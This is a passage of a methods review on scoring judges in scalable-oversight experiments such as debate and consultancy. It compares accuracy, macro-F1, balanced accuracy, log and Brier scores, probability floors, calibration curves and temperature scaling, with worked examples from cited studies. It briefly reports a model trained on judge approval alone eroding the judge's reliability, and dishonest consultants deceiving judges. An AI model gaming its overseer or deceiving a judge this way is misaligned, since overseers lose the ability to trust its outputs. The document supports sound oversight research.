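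The choice of macro-F1 made little difference to the main comparison, where accuracy rose clearly in the same three pairs and by only about a point in the other two. It mattered more in a side experiment where two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, macro-F1 was 5.6 points lower than with a single consultant (p = 0.003), while accuracy, calculated per round rather than per verdict, was only 2.4 points lower (p = 0.087). A reader who saw only the accuracy result might have concluded that a second consultant did no harm.

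### Alternatives to macro-F1

Macro-F1 still depends on the share of proposals that are correct. After consultancy, Gemini 3 Flash approved 74 of every 75 correct proposals and rejected 23 of every 45 wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same but 90% of the proposals were correct, its accuracy would rise from 81% to 94% and its macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.80, although the judge had not improved. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct proposals and on wrong ones, would stay at 0.75.

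For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between AI judges. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. They wanted to compare how often different models break the rules, and balanced accuracy suits that purpose because it determines how much of a real difference between two models shows up in the judge's verdicts. An overseer who mainly fears approving wrong answers may prefer to look at those errors directly.

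Kenton and colleagues used another measure for their 2026 training runs, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They preferred it partly because class imbalance affects it less than it affects accuracy. The share of correct solutions keeps changing during training, so accuracy could change even if the judge did not. The coefficient fell steadily when the model trained on the judge's approval alone, and held up for much longer when a critic took part.

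Whichever measure an experimenter prefers, the four counts behind it are worth publishing: correct proposals approved and rejected, and wrong proposals approved and rejected. Readers can calculate all of these measures from them. The counts also settle an ambiguity about macro F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) describes two formulas with that name. The second averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and rank classifiers differently.

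### Reading a recent comparison by accuracy

Accuracy remains the usual way to compare protocols. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* to test an alternative to debate. Two strong models that disagree about a question try to find the source of their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, a weak judge reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debate condition, neither model may change its answer. Averaged over all conditions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

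The researchers kept only hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right, so choosing between the models' answers by coin toss would score 50%, about the same as debate. The unaided judges scored only 19.6%, but they had to choose from all the options. Judges who read separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, scored 57.0%, so disagreement resolution's lead over this simpler baseline was about 5 points, not 13.

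The study divided 620 questions among three question sets and two pairs of models, leaving 72 to 153 questions in each group. One question in the smallest group changes accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Two judges answered every question, making twelve conditions. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in ten of them, and in eight the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The twelve results are not independent because both judges saw the same questions. The headline averages give each condition equal weight. Weighting by the number of questions gives about 63% for disagreement resolution and 51% for debate, a slightly smaller gap.

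The average gain was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On the hardest questions, accuracy with the second pair was lower with either kind of exchange than with separate arguments. GPT-4o-mini, for example, judged correctly 38.6% of the time with disagreement resolution, 34.7% with debate and 58.0% with separate arguments.

The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than 200 of those shared answers were wrong, and the judge rejected at most two of them. Its 62.1% accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the shared answer was correct. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair, with no discussion and no judge, would have been right 64.6% of the time, although an overseer would have to know which model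 was stronger.

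## Scoring by log-probability: how confidence is rewarded and punished

Unlike accuracy, the log score rewards a judge for reporting its actual confidence. But its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so a handful of answers can decide the result of an experiment. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005, journal version 2007) traces the log score to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952).

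### Why the best report is the true belief

Suppose a judge believes with probability q that the supersonic aircraft was on a commercial flight, and reports the probability r. If the commercial flight is the correct answer, the judge scores log r. If the test flight is correct, the judge scores log(1 - r). The judge therefore expects:

expected log score = q log r + (1 - q) log(1 - r)

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to r and set the result to zero:

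q / r - (1 - q) / (1 - r) = 0

Multiplying by r(1 - r) gives q(1 - r) = (1 - q)r, which simplifies to r = q. The second derivative, -q / r² - (1 - q) / (1 - r)², is always negative, so r = q is the only maximum. The log score is therefore strictly proper.

The expected loss from misreporting is the difference between the two expected scores:

expected loss = q log(q / r) + (1 - q) log((1 - q) / (1 - r))

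Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The table shows it for a judge who is 70% sure of the commercial flight.

| Reported probability | Expected accuracy | Expected log score | Loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.70 | -0.685 | 0.074 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | -0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | -0.611 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | -0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | -1.389 | 0.778 |

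Stating a confidence ten percentage points too high or too low lowers the score very little. Claiming 99% lowers it by more than 0.693, the difference in score between a perfect judge and a coin flip.

The derivation assumes that the judge wants the highest possible average score. People who dislike risk will move their reports towards 50% to avoid the worst outcomes. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) calculated how the size of this shift depends on the judge's risk tolerance, meaning the size of gamble the judge is comfortable with. When risk tolerance was about as large as the reward for a perfect answer over a coin flip, the best report could be about 20 percentage points away from the true belief. When it was ten times larger, the distance was under 4 points, and the log score distorted reports less than the two alternatives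 he tested. Bickel also warns that these scores are no longer proper if judges care about their rank, as they might when an experiment has a leaderboard. The experiment by Michael and colleagues had one for its human judges.

Strict propriety is useful even when a language model is only asked for a percentage and isn't optimising its score. It means that an experimenter cannot raise the expected score by making the model's probabilities more or less extreme, unless the change brings them closer to how often the model is right.

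### The score in bits

With base-2 logarithms, the log score rises by one bit of information each time the probability assigned to the correct answer doubles. McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, explains this with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1024. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities and so doubles the probability of the true number, and ten questions are enough to find it.

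The same counting works for a judge. A judge that gave the commercial flight a probability of 0.25 gains two bits on learning that it is the correct answer, because the probability rises fourfold to 1. A judge at 0.5 gains one bit, and a judge at 0.75 gains only 0.415. The score without its minus sign is therefore the amount the judge still had to learn when the session ended. The honest judge in the table, with a natural-log score of -0.611, expects to have 0.88 bits left to learn.

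Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so if the questions are independent, the sum of the log scores is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the entire answer key. The exponential of the average log score is the geometric mean of p, which many readers will find easier to picture. For example, an average of -0.45 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.64.

That number still depends on the questions. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of cases, since some sets are harder to predict than others. A common remedy is a skill score, which divides a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. However, Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

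### Only the probability of the true answer counts

The log score does not depend on how the judge divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers. In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that with three or more answers, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only smooth proper scores with this property. McCutcheon has since shown that the smoothness condition is unnecessary.

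The original proof is short. Let f(x) be the score for giving the true answer a probability of x. A judge whose true beliefs are q₁, q₂ and q₃ expects q₁f(x₁) + q₂f(x₂) + q₃f(x₃) from reporting x₁, x₂ and x₃. If honesty is the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not help, so:

q₁ f′(q₁) = q₂ f′(q₂)

This has to hold for every pair of beliefs, so x f′(x) is constant. The only functions with that property are multiples of log x, plus a constant.

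Other proper scores can produce results that look unfair, because a judge who gives the correct answer less probability can score better. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One judge gives the correct answer 0.60 and puts the other 0.40 on a single wrong answer. A second judge gives the correct answer 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.15. Under the usual alternative, which adds the squared errors over all four answers, the second judge does better (0.27 against 0.32, where lower is better). Bickel examined five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. If the instructors had used another score, such reversals would have occurred on all 15 questions every year, but rankings by total exam score would hardly have changed (correlation 0.99).

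With two answers, this advantage almost disappears. The wrong answer always gets 1 - p, so every score depends on p alone. The condition in the proof becomes q f′(q) = (1 - q) f′(1 - q). This only links the slope at q to the slope at 1 - q, and many functions satisfy it. Bickel found that with two answers, the three scores he compared all rank individual reports in the same order. They can still rank averages over many questions differently, and an oversight experiment depends on those averages.

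### A few confident mistakes can decide the score

In an experiment with 100 questions, a single answer at p = 0.000001 lowers the average by 0.138, a fifth of the difference between the average scores of a perfect judge and a coin flip. A single answer at p = 0 makes the average minus infinity.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether this is a fault. Shuford and colleagues, who otherwise favoured the log score, asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to wrongly call an event impossible. He also argued that the score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since forecasters rarely have a good reason to choose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 billion.

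McCutcheon argues that the penalty is fair, because someone who really considered an outcome impossible would bet any amount against it. He also argues that it is easy to avoid, because assigning the outcome a probability of even one in a trillion limits the penalty to about 40 bits if it occurs. The choice between two tiny probabilities also has little effect on the average score if the outcome really is that rare.

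McCutcheon's defence is convincing for a person who chooses their words carefully, but less so for the judges in oversight experiments. Their zero probabilities often come from rounding, a missing token or ten runs that happened to agree. Model judges are also often certain and wrong, so their mistakes are not rare enough for the tiny probabilities to average out.

Most experimenters therefore set a floor, a lowest value that p can take in the calculation. In the example with 100 questions, a floor of 0.01 reduces the damage from 0.138 to 0.046, and a floor of 0.05 reduces it to 0.030. But the floor can also decide which protocol wins. Consider two invented protocols, again with 100 questions each:

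- Under protocol A, the judge gives the correct answer 0.90 on 96 questions and 0.0001 on the other 4.
- Under protocol B, the judge gives the correct answer 0.80 on 95 questions and 0.40 on the other 5.

| Floor | Log score, A | Log score, B | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.470 | -0.258 | B |
| 0.001 | -0.377 | -0.258 | B |
| 0.01 | -0.285 | -0.258 | B |
| 0.05 | -0.221 | -0.258 | A |

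The order changes at a floor of about 0.02, so floors of 0.01 and 0.05, both reasonable choices, lead to opposite conclusions.

### Choosing and reporting a floor

The floor should reflect how finely the experiment can measure p. If the judge states whole percentages, "100%" could mean anything from 99.5% upwards, so a floor of 0.005 is reasonable. If p comes from repeated runs with smoothing, it needs no floor, because smoothing keeps it above zero.

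Errors in the answer key are another reason for a floor. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, about the share that debaters rated as incorrect in the study by Michael and colleagues. A judge who is always right and always 99.9% sure would have p = 0.001 on those questions, which alone would lower the average score by 0.21. A judge who doesn't know where the errors are can't be more than 97% sure of what the key contains. A floor below 0.03 would therefore mostly penalize judges for errors in the key. If the two reasons for a floor suggest different values, the larger one is safer.

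The limit has to apply at both ends. Suppose an experimenter counts every p below 0.05 as 0.05, but still gives the maximum score of zero for a correct answer given with certainty. Any judge who is at least 88% sure can then expect a better score from claiming certainty than from reporting their actual confidence. Counting every p above 0.95 as 0.95 solves this. A perfect judge then scores -0.051 instead of zero, and the score is proper again, though not strictly, because all reports above 0.95 count the same.

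The experimenter should fix the floor before looking at the results and use it for every protocol and for the unaided judge. The report should state the floor's value, how many answers it affected under each protocol, and what the scores would have been with a much lower and a much higher floor. If the ranking changes with the floor, as it does in the table, then one protocol produces better judgments most of the time and the other produces fewer very confident errors. Which protocol is preferable depends on how much harm such an error would do, so more data would not settle the choice.

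### The Brier score

The main alternative to setting a floor is a score with a built-in limit. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected in order to improve their scores. For two answers, the Brier score is the average of (1 - p)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. Brier added up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every value, and some authors still do.

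A judge who believes q and reports r expects:

expected Brier score = q(1 - r)² + (1 - q)r² = q(1 - q) + (r - q)²

The judge can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. The expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the distance between the report and the judge's actual belief, whether the report is too high or too low. For a judge who is 70% sure, the penalty is 0.01 for reporting 0.60 or 0.80, and 0.084 for reporting 0.99.

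In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell which days would be wet could announce "no rain" with certainty every time, or give a 30% chance of rain every time. Accuracy is 70% either way, but the Brier score is 0.30 for the first strategy and 0.21 for the second.

The Brier score is bounded, so one answer out of 100 can never change the average by more than 0.01. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write their formulas with logarithms but recommend Brier scores for calculations, to avoid infinities, and used them for all their reported results.

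The drawback of this stability is that the Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of extreme confidence. It is 0.9801 for p = 0.01 and 0.9998 for p = 0.0001, a difference of only 0.02. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the score by 0.11, more than five times as much. The log score changes by 4.6 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

Which behaviour is preferable depends on how people will use the judge's probabilities. An overseer might act on the judge's answer only if its probability is above some threshold, such as 0.99 if acting on a wrong answer is 99 times worse than failing to act on a right one. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that every proper score amounts to a weighted average of the overseer's losses over all possible thresholds. Accuracy puts all the weight on 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score weights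 a threshold c by 1 / (c(1 - c)), which is about 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5.

The log score is the natural choice if the overseer would skip further checks only when the judge is nearly certain. If nobody will rely on the difference between 99% and 99.99% confidence, the Brier score is closer to measuring what matters.

Another weakness of the Brier score, even with two answers per question, is that it can rank judges differently depending on whether the experimenter scores related questions one by one or as a set. In McCutcheon's example, two forecasters predict rain in New York and Tokyo. One gives 1/2 for both cities, and the other gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both. If the Brier scores for the two cities are added up, the second forecaster does better, with 0.48 to the first's 0.50 (lower is better). If the four combinations of weather are treated as one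 question with four answers, the first does better, with 0.75 to the second's 0.84. The second forecaster gets the better log score both ways, because the logarithms of the separate probabilities add up to the logarithm of the combined one.

### When the two scores disagree

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. Four models acted as judges, assessing 517 programs that 15 people had written with AI assistance during a programming contest. Each model read the problem, the code and, where available, parts of the participant's exchanges with AI tools, then stated the probability that the contest system had accepted the program. The system had accepted 158 of the programs (31%). No agents argued before these judges, but the scoring problem is the same as in an oversight experiment.

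The study reports log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last row, which is not from the study, shows what a judge would have scored by giving every program a 31% chance.

| Judge | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.524 (0.323 to 0.762) | 0.072 (0.049 to 0.101) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.548 (0.438 to 0.667) | 0.167 (0.134 to 0.205) |
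| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.655 (1.229 to 2.128) | 0.281 (0.219 to 0.342) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.777 (2.216 to 3.340) | 0.305 (0.251 to 0.355) |
| Always 31% | 0.616 | 0.212 |

DeepSeek's model did far better than GPT-5.2 on the Brier score, but the two were practically tied on log loss. DeepSeek's model was also clearly better at telling good programs from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.82.

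Confident mistakes by DeepSeek's model explain the tie. The model made 47 wrong decisions, and in 27 of them it had given an accepted program a probability of 0.2 or less. It also gave 221 of the 517 programs a probability of exactly zero. Amin and colleagues do not say how many of those the contest had accepted, but some of the model's mistakes must have been extreme to produce its two published scores. If it had always given the true outcome at least 1%, its log loss could have been at most 0.39 with a Brier score of 0.072, but it was 0.524. GPT-5.2's results don't require such mistakes, because a judge that gave the true outcome 59% every time would have had almost the same two scores.

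The confidence intervals fit this explanation. DeepSeek's interval for log loss is nearly twice as wide as GPT-5.2's, although its interval for the Brier score is narrower. This is typical of an average that depends on a few very large values.

The calculation must also have included a floor, although the study doesn't mention one. Gemini gave 181 programs a probability of exactly 1, and the published curves imply that the contest had rejected about 70 of them. Without a floor, Gemini's log loss would have been infinite. The size of the floor strongly affects DeepSeek's result. With a floor of 0.000001, for example, ten accepted programs with a probability of zero would have added 0.27 to DeepSeek's log loss, about half the total, but only 0.02 to its Brier score.

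A higher floor would have broken the tie in DeepSeek's favor. If every probability had been limited to between 0.05 and 0.95, DeepSeek's log loss would have been at most 0.33 and GPT-5.2's at least 0.44, whatever the individual probabilities were. DeepSeek's model is the better choice for an overseer who only needs accept-or-reject decisions, or who treats zero as "probably not". An overseer who plans to discard every program with a probability of zero unread should first find out how many of those programs are good.

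## Reading the two scores together

A judge can pick the right answer four times out of five and still have a log score no better than a coin flip's. Both numbers can be correct because each adds up the losses of people who act on the judge's answer, but weights those people differently. Accuracy includes only people who act whenever the judge thinks an answer is more likely than not, while the log score also includes people who act only when the judge is almost sure.

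### Adding up decisions at every threshold

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to print the statement that the supersonic aircraft was on a commercial flight. Printing it incurs a loss of c if it is false, and leaving it out incurs a loss of 1 - c if it is true, where c is between 0 and 1. If the judge gives the statement a probability of x, the expected loss is (1 - x)c from printing it and x(1 - c) from leaving it out. Printing has the lower expected loss when x is above c, so c is the overseer's threshold.

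Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that any proper score adds up such losses over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) for each. The statement about the commercial flight is true, so the only possible mistake is to leave it out, and every overseer whose threshold is above p makes that mistake. Their total loss is:

loss = ∫ (1 - c) w(c) dc, from c = p to c = 1

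The three scores differ only in the weights.

| Score | Weight w(c) | Integral for the true answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 at c = 0.5, zero elsewhere | 2 × (1 - 0.5) if p is below 0.5 | 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one |
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | ∫ 2(1 - c) dc | (1 - p)² |
| Log score | 1 / (c(1 - c)) | ∫ (1 / c) dc | -log p |

If a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, its log loss is 4.6, and half of that comes from thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1. An overseer with a threshold in this range would print the statement unless the judge was nearly certain it was false. The same thresholds account for 17% of the Brier loss and none of the loss in accuracy.

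*Every pooling rule has its world* notes that the log weights, unlike those of the Brier score, have no finite total, so they can't exactly describe the thresholds of any real group of overseers. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a house fire. Whether the chance is 1% or 0.01% matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters to anyone. Limiting p at both ends removes the thresholds beyond those limits from the log score, which is a reasonable way to reflect how little differences between such extreme probabilities matter.

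A Murphy diagram plots the average loss over all questions at each threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) recommends it for comparing forecasts because it shows which forecast is better for which users. A protocol whose curve is lower at every threshold does better on every proper score, but if the curves cross, the better protocol depends on how much weight the score gives each threshold.

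The curves cross for the two invented protocols in the discussion of floors. Under protocol A, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on 96 questions and 0.0001 on the other four. Under protocol B, it gave the correct answer 0.80 on 95 questions and 0.40 on the other five.

| Threshold c | Average loss, A | Average loss, B | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 0 | B |
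| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.025 | A |
| 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.150 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Equal |

Protocol A is better for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, and protocol B for those between 0.0001 and 0.4. The log score without a floor favours B overall because it gives so much weight to thresholds near zero.

The loss at a single threshold depends only on whether the judge's probability is above or below that threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate a proper score from one yes-or-no answer per question. If a judge is uncomfortable giving percentages, an experimenter could therefore ask whether an answer is at least 80% likely, and vary the figure between questions. This gives a noisier estimate than asking for the probability itself.

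### How confidence alone moves the log score

A judge who is right on 80% of questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% has an average log score of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = -0.50. Multiplying the judge's log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)), by a positive constant changes its confidence but keeps every verdict the same.

| Log-odds multiplied by | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Log score | Brier score |
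|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (ties) | -0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | -0.54 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | -0.50 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | -0.62 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | -0.85 | 0.194 |

Doubling the log-odds removes more than half of the judge's advantage over a coin flip in log-probability score, and tripling them makes its score clearly worse than a coin flip's. The score falls to the coin-flip value of -0.69 at a stated confidence of about 96%. The Brier score also gets worse, but even if the judge always claimed complete certainty, it would be 0.20, still better than the coin flip's 0.25.

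A log score near -0.69 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The judge may be unable to tell which answer is correct and assign probabilities near 0.5, or it may usually favor the correct answer but be far too confident. Accuracy usually distinguishes the two, since the first judge is right about half the time and the second is right more often.

A useful benchmark is the score of a judge who states its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence on every question:

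benchmark = a log a + (1 - a) log(1 - a)

A well-calibrated judge whose confidence varies from question to question can expect to at least match this benchmark, because its confidence also indicates which verdicts are more likely to be correct. If a judge scores well below the benchmark, miscalibrated confidence has lowered its score by more than any such information has raised it.

### Judges who were usually right and scored like a coin

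Michael and colleagues' study of human judges is the best-documented case of the two scores disagreeing. They collected 413 sessions in 2023 with nineteen people, who both argued and judged. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

The judge stated a probability before the arguments began and again after each round. The screen showed what the judge would score if either answer turned out to be correct. The final score was log₂ p minus 0.05 for each additional round. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and their incentive to score well was the leaderboard.

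The deduction discouraged judges from continuing for so many rounds that they saw most of the story. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. A calibrated judge at 50% would need a larger increase, to about 63% in one round, to come out ahead.

The amount to add back depends on what counts as a round. The scoring formula counts the times the judge chose to continue, but an appendix to the study counts turns taken, so the table covers both the average number of rounds and one fewer. All scores use base-2 logarithms, so a judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5 scores -1.

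| Condition | Sessions | Rounds | Accuracy | Published score | Deduction added back | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | -0.89 | -0.76 to -0.81 | -0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | -1.24 | -1.04 to -1.09 | -0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | -1.20 | -1.01 to -1.06 | -0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | -1.16 | -0.95 to -1.00 | -0.72 |

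Even with the deduction added back, the judges in the last three conditions only score about the same as the coin. Most of the remaining problem must be misplaced confidence. These judges fall short of the benchmark by 0.21 to 0.30 bits per session, and those in human debates by 0.12 to 0.17. Judges could have reached the benchmark just by keeping their verdicts and stating the same sensible probability every time. A judge who was right 80% of the time and always stated 96% confidence would score -0.98, about the same as the judges who consulted GPT-4.

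The calibration results are consistent with this. Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they stated a confidence of 90% or more. In human debates, judgments with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, barely more than the 84% for all judgments. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The errors in the answer key may explain some of the apparent overconfidence at 90% and above.

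The scores also agree with the study's figures for bits gained per round. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates, or 0.24 over 2.7 rounds, which would raise a judge's log-probability from -1 to -0.76, the upper estimate in the table. They gained 0.01 bits per round in both human and GPT-4 consultancies, and 0.00 in GPT-4 debates.

A figure of 0.00 bits for GPT-4 debates means that the judges' gains on the questions they got right and their losses on those they got wrong cancelled out, so the judges could still have learned something from the debates. The loss on a single question can be far larger than the gain. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 99% gains 0.99 bits, whereas lowering it from 50% to 1% loses 5.6 bits.

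The agents also differed in what they told the judge. Human debaters quoted 362 characters of new material from the story per round, and GPT-4 debaters quoted 127. Redundant material made up 35% of what GPT-4 debaters quoted, compared with 3% in human debates. Human consultants quoted the most new material, 402 characters per round, but when they argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

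The researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through, so the mix of participants differed between conditions, which limits the comparison. Human debate still does best on accuracy, log score and calibration, which makes its advantage over human consultancy more convincing than any one of these measures would alone. For GPT-4, debate and consultancy are too close on all three to say which is better.

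### Checking calibration

When the log score is worse than the accuracy would suggest, the next step is to plot a calibration curve. The experimenter groups the verdicts by stated confidence, such as 50-60% and 60-70%, and plots the share of correct verdicts in each group against the group's average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The average calibration error is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, usually weighted by the number of verdicts in each group.

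The data behind *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* show that a model judge can be severely overconfident. In the group where token probabilities favoured answer A most strongly, at 0.98 on average, A was the better answer only 61% of the time. A judge who always said 98% and was right 61% of the time would have a natural-log score of -1.54, compared with -0.69 for a judge who always said 50%. When the model stated a percentage instead, the top group averaged 0.88 and A was better 76% of the time.

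The direction of the error varies too. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that stated confidence was generally too high, but agreement between repeated runs was too high in some model families and too low in others. An experimenter should therefore look at each model's curve before lowering its confidence.

A single calibration curve for all questions can hide two opposite errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models that decided whether content was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an average calibration error of 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful content and 0.73 on harmless content, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. The equivalent precaution in a consultancy experiment is to plot one curve for sessions in which the consultant argued for the true answer and another for sessions in which the consultant argued for the false answer.

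Loveday and colleagues warn that small changes in the group boundaries can also alter the curve drastically, and use isotonic regression instead. This method fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises, and so determines the groups from the data. With only 76 sessions, as in one of the conditions above, either method leaves few verdicts in each group.

Good calibration alone is not evidence of good judgment. A judge who says 50% on every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Hu found a less extreme example in OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful content.

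### Accuracy at several confidence cut-offs

An overseer may be able to use the judge's confidence even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the judge is right more often when it is more confident. The overseer can then accept the confident verdicts and check the others. To test this, the experimenter removes all verdicts below a confidence cut-off, calculates accuracy on the rest, and repeats this at several cut-offs. The experimenter should also report the share of questions that remain at each cut-off, because any judge can look accurate on a few easy questions.

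Khan and colleagues did this with human judges in 2024. They recruited 30 people and, after a trial phase, kept 21 based on how much they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were, not on how often they answered correctly. In the test phase, the judges made 953 judgments and were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time.

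In debates where the judge read a finished transcript, 65% of the judgments had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the other 35% of judgments must have been correct about 77% of the time. They contained about two thirds of the mistakes, so rechecking them would have been a good use of an overseer's time.

Debate had higher accuracy than consultancy at every cut-off. Khan's judges were also somewhat underconfident after debates, while Michael's were overconfident at the top of the scale. One reason for the difference may be that Khan's judges couldn't state more than 95% confidence. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts as Khan's judges, its accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts, especially after consultancy.

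This check does not depend on the scale of the judge's confidence. If all of a judge's log-odds triple, its verdicts keep the same order from most to least confident, so its accuracy on any given share of the most confident ones does not change. A judge with a poor log score may therefore do well on this check. If a judge does poorly on both, its confidence carries little information about which of its verdicts are wrong.

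### Recalibration on held-out questions

Recalibrating the judge's probabilities separates error due to wrongly scaled confidence from error due to missing information. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes calibration error as the part of a loss that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error as the part that would remain.

The simplest adjustment is temperature scaling, which Kumaran used on token probabilities. It divides every log-odds value by one constant, T, and leaves the verdicts and the order of the questions by confidence unchanged. Any change in the log score can then come only from the scale of the confidence. A T above 1 reduces confidence and a T below 1 increases it. (This T is unrelated to the temperature setting for generating text.)

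The procedure takes four steps:

1. Divide the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions, such as those about the same story, together.
2. On one half, find the T that gives the best log score.
3. Apply this T to the other half and calculate the log score there.
4. Exchange the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The experimenter must fit T to the probability of a particular answer, such as answer A, or to the judge's confidence in its own verdict. Fitting T to p directly makes no sense, because p is always the probability of the correct answer, and an adjustment that could use this fact would raise every p to 1.

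Suppose two judges both have a natural-log score of -0.69. The first assigns 50% to each answer every time, while the second is right on 80% of questions and is always about 96% confident. Recalibration leaves the first judge's score at -0.69. The second judge's best T is about 2.4, which lowers its confidence to 80% and raises its score to -0.50, because its answers were already informative but overconfident.

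In practice, fitting a single constant often removes much of the calibration error. Hu fitted one temperature T per model on half of the data and reduced the average calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But temperature scaling can't correct a bias towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, and would do so at any T.

A very low calibration error after recalibration may also be less impressive than it looks. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a single temperature to reduce the error from 0.24–0.40 to 0.03–0.06. The fitted T was 20.1, the highest value the search allowed. At that temperature, a stated 99% becomes 56%, and even a recalibrated confidence of 73% requires original odds of more than 500 million to one. The error fell mostly because recalibration heavily discounted confidence scores that meant little to begin with. The experimenter should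 therefore check the log score after recalibration as well as the calibration error.

Small samples can make matters worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted temperatures on 32 or 64 judgments and tested them on much larger sets.

| Task | Judgments used to fit T | T | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
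| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

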